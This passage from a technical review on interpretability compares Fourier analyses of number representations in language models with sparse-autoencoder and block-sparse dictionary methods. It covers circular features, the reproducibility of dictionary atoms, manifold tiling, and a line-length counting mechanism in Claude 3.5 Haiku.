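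The circles are also redundant. A number's position on the period-10 circle determines its positions on the period-2 and period-5 circles, and the period-100 circle could distinguish all two-digit numbers by itself. But consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, which makes them about as hard to separate as with a single frequency modulo 113. On the period-2 circle, they are at opposite points. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

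Llama's neurons can multiply, unlike the ReLU neurons in most of the small networks. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons had one factor that responded mainly to the starting hour and another that responded mainly to the number of hours added. This could supply the products of sines and cosines that the addition formulas need. For plain sums, however, both factors of every neuron responded to both numbers.

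A language model may also use several methods at once. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic to neurons that each apply a simple heuristic, though it leaves some causally important neurons unclassified. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers and examined its last layer as it wrote each digit. The activations formed ten clusters, one per digit, and each cluster was divided according to the carry from the column to the right. The paper's description of these sums does not use circles.

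The carry appeared to come from a continuous estimate. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this amount with some noise, which would explain why its errors cluster where the true value is close to a whole number. Their proposal doesn't rule out circular representations in earlier layers, since the last layer mostly reflects which digit comes next.

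Researchers can run a model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, but only in a few of the ways a person might phrase them, so they lack a complete table of inputs. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts decoded numbers poorly from natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both.

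### Were the periods found or assumed?

In all these analyses, researchers started with tokens they already knew were numbers, arranged in numerical order. Goodfire acknowledges in its post that its researchers would not have discovered the addition module without earlier work on Fourier features.

Researchers chose the shorter periods largely from the data. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every whole-number period up to 150, and 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. The signal at longer periods was spread out, and they chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit a decimal system. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 for a similar reason. Their peak at period 2 depended on how many numbers they analyzed. It appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361, because no frequency has a period of exactly 2 when the count is odd. They kept that period because it improved the patching results.

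Even genuine Fourier peaks may reveal less than they seem to. Any function of a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so its Fourier expansion can contain only a constant and waves of periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A lookup table with an arbitrary vector for each last digit could therefore produce all four short periods that Zhou and colleagues found.

Comparisons with other bases only partly address this problem. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the embeddings of some numbers and tested them on others. Probes built from sines and cosines were nearly perfect for most models and consistently beat linear, logarithmic and binary ones. They scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so their success wasn't due to flexibility alone. But neither the other probes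 nor Kantamneni and Tegmark's polynomial repeat every ten numbers, so beating them is evidence for a periodic code but not specifically for circles over decimal digits.

The neurons in Llama are better evidence for circles. They form separate groups for periods 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to its own directions. This would not be expected from a lookup table for the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a circle of period 100 without using the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers still fell near their correct positions on it. They take this as evidence of a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies such shapes in a counting task.

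### Peaks without usable information

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model it examined, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and word embeddings that predate transformers. The same peaks appeared in raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM scored about 0, although its Fourier peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

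To see how this can happen, group N numbers by their remainder modulo T and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues showed that the total power at period T and its harmonics, the shorter waves that fit a whole number of times into T, is

power = N × variance of the group averages

The power at a Fourier peak doesn't measure the variation within each group. If that variation is large in the directions that distinguish the groups, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to chance however large the power is.

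Another experiment replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs. The spectrum of the transformer's embeddings still had peaks, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Peaks in the spectrum alone are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits. This objection doesn't apply to the patching and ablation experiments, which test what the model does with its activations.

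Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone, with the numbers written in different bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings. In base 15, they could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks in the embeddings' Fourier spectrum fell at arbitrary frequencies, and the probes did no better than chance. The periods changed with the base, so they can't simply reflect an analyst's preference for multiples of ten.

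Tokenization also affected which periods the networks learned. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits, learned clear decimal periods. In that setup, each answer token is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry. When every number fitted in one token, the periods varied between runs and had no reliable connection to decimal digits. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues saw no short periods in the GPT-2-XL they trained from scratch, since its numbers were also single tokens.

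Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models and found that all of them had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. The perfect score therefore means little on its own, but the models agreed less on other tokens. They also moved activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer when a model was about to make a mistake. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because the intervention supplied the answer, it shows that the model can use this pattern but doesn't show that the model's own faulty waves caused the errors.

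OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found that its number embeddings barely resembled waves, and their sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. The model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Later layers might build circles from these embeddings, but accurate addition evidently doesn't require circles in the input embeddings.

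## Comparisons with sparse dictionaries

Researchers could find circles in language models because they already knew which tokens were numbers and how to order them. Nobody has this kind of prior knowledge about most of what a language model represents. Sparse autoencoders don't need it, because they learn a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. They have become the most widely used method for breaking activations into parts.

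### What each method fixes in advance

A Fourier expansion describes a function of the input, while a dictionary describes vectors of activations, but researchers can apply both to the same layer. If v(a) is the layer's activation vector for the number a modulo p, then

v(a) = Σ_k v̂(k) χ_k(a)

where each coefficient v̂(k) is now a vector. The Fourier expansion therefore also writes the activation as a weighted sum of directions. The weights are known waves, and averaging over the inputs gives the directions. With a dictionary, training has to find both.

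| | Fourier expansion | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst must know | The input bits, or the group and each input's place in it | Nothing about the input |
| Building blocks | Fixed waves or parities | Directions chosen by training |
| Number of blocks | Exactly enough to express any function | Usually many more than the layer's dimensions |
| Coefficients | Unique | Depend on the encoder, since many combinations give the same vector |
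| Meaning of "sparse" | Few terms in total | Few atoms on each input |

The waves are orthogonal as functions of the input, but the directions v̂(k) need not be, so two frequencies can overlap inside a layer.

Sparse dictionaries also rest on assumptions about the data, which depend on the encoder's design. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these assumptions geometrically. In a ReLU autoencoder, each atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the design suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active atoms on each input, so it suits concepts that occupy separate ranges of angles and all need about the same number of atoms. On artificial clusters, the ReLU autoencoder had no atom that fired selectively for a concept that a flat boundary could not separate,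 but an autoencoder whose encoder used distances to learned prototypes did. Changing the encoder can therefore change which concepts an analyst finds.

### Different runs, different atoms

Two people who compute the Fourier coefficients of the same function get the same numbers. To test whether dictionaries are equally reproducible, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each atom in one dictionary with an atom in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. An atom counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

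Training runs shared 42% of their atoms for dictionaries of about 32,000 atoms on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the atoms in each had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched atoms still had clear interpretations, so each run misses some features that a person would recognise. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries, longer training and ReLU autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty.

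More training data improves a dictionary's atoms, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its atoms closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the individual atoms are right.

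Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the atoms converge as data grows if four conditions hold. Three concern the training objective, the sampling and the optimiser. The fourth is that all optimal solutions contain the same atoms. If this condition fails, more data cannot compensate.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which the best solution is unique. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a non-negative combination of at most K atoms out of M. Suppose also that any 2K atoms are linearly independent, with some margin, and that the inputs use every combination of K atoms in enough different proportions. Then every exact dictionary of this kind with the same M and K has the same atoms. A dictionary with fewer atoms can also be exact, but only if some activation vectors combine at least 2K of them.

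Real dictionaries are probably smaller than the full list of features, so Peng and colleagues also studied what a dictionary of m atoms can recover. They proved that a nearly optimal dictionary of this size contains every true atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. If the ith most common atom has frequency proportional to 1/i², this guarantees recovery of on the order of √m atoms, though dictionaries recovered many more in simulations.

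The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, with up to 131,072 atoms. Between 26% and 59% of directions were shared between dictionaries trained on different data, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions of greatest variance. When features were matched by their activations instead of their directions, 60% to 66% persisted across sizes and 22% to 61% were shared across training data.

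These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they appear to. The 70% covers only the features of a small dictionary, which tend to be common ones. Paulo and Belrose counted every feature in large dictionaries and required the encoder and decoder weights to match at the same time. A network's common features may be largely reproducible while many of its rare ones are not.

A sparse autoencoder can report the wrong features even when its atoms are correct. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane. If their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, projecting their sum onto the three directions gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After a ReLU, only the first feature remains, at less than half its true strength. They also proved that, for a simplified autoencoder and overlapping features arranged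 in this way, the true directions still minimise the reconstruction error, so minimising this error does not correct the mistake. When features are so rare that no two are active together, the problem disappears and the best solution is unique.

### One circle, two descriptions

Suppose a layer represents an angle θ as a point on a circle of radius 1. The Fourier description captures this exactly with two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ.

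Now suppose a dictionary may use only one atom at a time, with a non-negative coefficient. If its m atoms point in evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is at most 180/m degrees away from any point. With the best coefficient, the squared error is the squared sine of the angle between the point and its atom, so the largest error is sin²(180°/m). Bringing the largest error below 1% takes 32 atoms, and bringing the average error below 1% still takes 19.

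If two atoms can be active at once, three evenly spaced atoms are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, because each point is a non-negative combination of the two atoms on either side of it. Adding more atoms can't improve the reconstruction, but it does make the coefficients smaller. Halfway between two atoms that are 120 degrees apart, both coefficients have to be 1, because the two vectors partly cancel. Atoms that are closer together cancel less. With m evenly spaced atoms, the sum of the two coefficients, averaged around the circle, is tan(π/m)/(π/m).

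| Atoms | Largest squared error, one active | Average sum of coefficients, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 14.6% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.96% | 1.003 |

The usual sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum, so it continues to reward extra atoms after the reconstruction is perfect.

A real encoder may not be able to produce these optimal coefficients, because it computes each one from a single weighted sum. For three atoms with two active, no weighted sum gives the right values on both sides of an atom. A ReLU encoder is exact for four atoms at right angles, where each coefficient is the point's component along the atom, or zero if that component is negative. For example, a point at 30 degrees gets coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5 on two atoms and zero on the others. This is the Fourier description, with separate atoms for the positive and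 negative values of the cosine and the sine.

The uniqueness theorem does not cover a circle centred on zero. Opposite points on the circle add up to zero, so if each were a non-negative combination of at most K atoms, the two combinations together would make at most 2K atoms linearly dependent, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The circle also has no unique dictionary, because turning all the atoms by the same angle gives another dictionary with the same errors. The plane containing the circle is unique, and so is the wave of each frequency once the analyst knows how the inputs are arranged around the circle.

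### Tiling in trained autoencoders

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points from such a circle. As the table would suggest, the loss kept falling slightly as they added atoms, up to several dozen. The atoms tiled the circle, each active on a short arc.

Michaud and colleagues worried that autoencoders might spend their atoms on ever finer tiles instead of finding new features. In their model, the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n atoms falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of atoms N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

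N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold where tiling lowered the loss, and all the others were single directions. An autoencoder with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

The problem went away when the points also varied in their distance from zero. The loss then stopped improving at about 2d atoms for a manifold that spans d dimensions, or the four atoms described above for a circle. This is probably because an encoder can restrict an atom to a narrow arc only at one radius. If an atom fires when the point's component along it exceeds 0.9, it covers about 26 degrees on either side at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, and it never fires at radius 0.5. Features in language models vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider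 this the best argument against severe tiling in practice, but they leave the question open.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and these atoms reconstruct every point on it.
- **Shattering.** Different atoms represent different parts of the manifold, with almost no overlap.
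- **Dilution.** Many atoms represent overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole.

An idealised sparse decoder provably captures a manifold if the reconstruction is good, some k atoms span the manifold's k-dimensional space, and every two atoms in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, where k = 2, the last condition requires atoms to be more than about 70 degrees apart. A tiling of 32 atoms doesn't meet it, because neighbouring atoms are only about 11 degrees apart.

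Bhalla and colleagues first tested dictionaries on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Capture was best when the autoencoder used about four atoms per input and got worse with fewer or more. They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. Explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded each manifold's dimension, so the dictionaries were in the dilution regime. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one atom fired for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

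The results for years are particularly relevant to Fourier analysis. Most of the dictionaries had some atoms that fired every ten years, according to the last digit, and others that marked the decade. The autoencoders were not given the information that years are numbers or that they are written in base ten. They learned the period of ten without supervision, but divided it among several atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent tilings explain why different runs find different atoms. This is plausible for coarse tilings. If one run covers a circle with three atoms and another uses the same three turned by 60 degrees, the best similarity is 0.5, and no atom counts as shared. But if each run uses 32 evenly spaced atoms, every atom is within about 5.6 degrees of one from the other run, so their similarity is at least 0.995. Fine tilings of circles would pass the decoder half of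 Paulo and Belrose's stability test, so they can't explain the low overlap.

An analyst can also try to reassemble a manifold from its atoms. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped atoms by the similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. An earlier version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), reports finding circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B this way. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity often fails to identify which atoms belong together. Grouping atoms by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to worked better, and also revealed a manifold they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

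### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives both kinds of description for one mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The model learns to predict line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. To do so, it must track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with that width and check whether the next word fits.

Researchers at Anthropic started with a dictionary of 10 million features. They found ten features that each fire for a different range of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At most counts, two of them are active. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

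They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. The ten features reconstruct this curve well, with slight kinks near each atom. Ten atoms are enough for 150 counts because the model blends two or three neighbouring atoms at a time, much like the circle with two active atoms.

The researchers tested the curve by replacing the six coordinates for the current count with those for another count, and the predicted line breaks changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break.

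The curve also explains a pattern that the list of features does not. The vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again. The same ripples appear in a simplified model with 150 points around a closed loop. In this model, the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are around the loop, so the eigenvectors of the similarity table are waves, as they are for modular addition. Compressing the points into five dimensions keeps only the constant and the two lowest frequencies, and removing the other frequencies produces the ripples. Real character counts don't wrap around, so this explanation is only approximate for them.

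The geometric description is clearest when the model compares the current character count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the head respond when the end of the line is near. One head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Describing the same step with features takes a long list of pairwise interactions, such as "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" with "this line has 35 to 50 so far". The researchers call this burden a complexity tax.

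But the researchers probably wouldn't have found the curve without the features. They had first tried to study the task with probes and patching alone and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The dictionary revealed the right variables, and the researchers then used the geometry to explain how the model compares them. A geometric analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and requires a variable, such as a count, along which to arrange the activations.

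### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used dictionary features to study how the same model adds 36 and 59. They built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. One of its two main paths estimated the sum. The other used features that work like entries in a lookup table, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, to find the last digit, 5. Combining the two gives 95.

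This division resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, where long waves determined the size of the answer and short waves the last digit. But the two descriptions break the computation into very different parts. A feature that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 is one dictionary atom, but it has ten Fourier coefficients of equal size over the ten possible last digits. A feature that fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 is also one atom, but it has 100 equal coefficients over the pairs of last digits.

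Features for last digits don't rule out that the model represents those digits on a circle. If it places the ten last digits around a circle, a dictionary with one atom per digit can reconstruct every position exactly with a single active atom. Training a sparse autoencoder would favour this solution over two waves that are active on almost every number. The lookup features are somewhat better evidence for a table, since rotation works the same way for every pair of digits. But the sparsity penalty also favours atoms that respond to few inputs, so part of this pattern could come from the method.

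The dictionary description was better at showing where else the model uses the same parts. The lookup features also fired in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as tables of measurements and citations in which the year follows from the volume number. Analysing only a grid of sums would have missed this. But the waves in GPT-J helped explain why its wrong answers are so often off by exactly 10, which a list of features active on one correct sum could not explain. Because the two descriptions are of different models, comparing them can't settle which is closer to the mechanism.

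### Open-ended concepts and known symmetries

Dictionaries are most useful when nobody can list the relevant variables. In their largest dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature is a narrower case of another. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. No group operation connects these concepts, and they have no natural order for computing a transform. One could still apply Fourier analysis on bits by treating each concept as a bit, but someone would first have to list the concepts.

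Fourier methods work best when the task's symmetry is known, as in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, or when the task provides the basis, as Wang and colleagues showed for addition and exclusive-or.

Fourier methods are also well suited to studying interactions between inputs. A dictionary might contain an atom that fires on a negated compliment, but the atom's direction doesn't show which words have to appear together. SPEX measures this directly by searching for parities over masked words. The two methods could also be combined, since an atom's activation is a function of which words are masked and so has a Fourier expansion.

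### Blocks of directions

Block-sparse methods change the unit of a dictionary from one direction to a small group of directions, called a block. On each input, only a few blocks are active, but the coefficients within an active block can take any values, including negative ones. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, aim to minimise

½‖v − v′‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

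where v is the activation vector and v′ its reconstruction. This can't be minimised efficiently in general, so they tried three approximations. The simplest keeps the k blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest.

One block of two directions reconstructs the circle exactly. Rotating the two directions within their plane changes the coefficients but not the reconstruction, so the result identifies the plane but not the axes within it. The plane is the part of the Fourier description that doesn't require knowing the angle.

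Fel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for the atoms of a TopK autoencoder. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Even with 16 directions available, the average block used only about three.

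Part of the saving comes from specifying fewer choices. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, using an ordinary dictionary of the same size would mean naming 30 atoms out of 3,000, which takes about 239 bits.

The most interesting result for Fourier analysis concerns InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, and had used sparse autoencoders to find more detectors for the orientations in between. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to curves at every orientation. They then showed the network artificial curves rotated through a full turn and expressed the block's output as a sum of waves.

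| Wave | Repeats after | Share of the block's variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 360 degrees | 59% |
| Second | 180 degrees | 18% |
| Third | 120 degrees | 12% |

The second wave explains an old observation, that some curve detectors respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Here the dictionary found the right subspace without any information about orientation, and Fourier analysis described its structure. The researchers, however, had to recognise that the block related to orientation before they could choose the waves.

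Any periodic response has a Fourier expansion, so Fel and colleagues also compared the result with a random baseline, which did not concentrate its variance in the same way. The three waves describe the block's activity, but these measurements don't test how later layers use each wave. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Goodfire's post about the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun warn that block sparsity is unlikely to suit every kind of model. Blocks can also split a concept, just as atoms do. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes blocks of different sizes and a different selection rule that reduces this splitting.

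### A missing test on modular addition

The obvious way to compare the two approaches is to train a sparse autoencoder on a network that adds modulo a prime and check whether it recovers the known frequencies. No one appears to have published such a test with a standard sparse autoencoder.

The closest comparison is an experiment in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). The researchers trained crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once, on a one-layer transformer for modular addition. They added a penalty that pushes each neuron to depend mainly on one feature. The reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature accounted for more than about 60% of a neuron's total. The researchers had expected a limit of this kind, because each neuron carries both a sine and a cosine of its frequency. The same penalty harmed reconstruction less in a small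 language model trained on children's stories. The experiment tests how far a dictionary can separate the features in each neuron, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary dictionary would recover the sines and cosines.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) analyses a modular addition transformer by looking for new coordinates with few interactions between layers, instead of learning a large set of atoms. The researchers still needed the Fourier basis to interpret those coordinates. They computed the coordinates' Fourier expansions over all 113² inputs and used these to label each coordinate by frequency.

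A sparse autoencoder would probably not recover the frequencies. Suppose the useful activity in the hidden layer consists of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for five frequencies w, all with equal strength. These ten values are non-zero for almost every sum, so the Fourier description is not sparse. But a dictionary with one atom for each of the 113 possible sums would reconstruct every activation exactly with a single active atom, the fewest possible.

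A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 could implement this solution. For each candidate sum c, its encoder would project the activation onto the atom for c, which gives a score proportional to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. The score is highest for the correct c, and the network's output weights compute the same scores. The dictionary would therefore reproduce the last step of the algorithm, but its atoms would only represent the 113 possible answers, not the rotations used to compute them.

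This calculation applies to the best solution that uses one atom at a time. An autoencoder with fewer atoms, or one that can use ten at once, might find the circles or divide them into arcs. Testing this would take little compute, and the results would be easy to score because the right answer is known for these networks.
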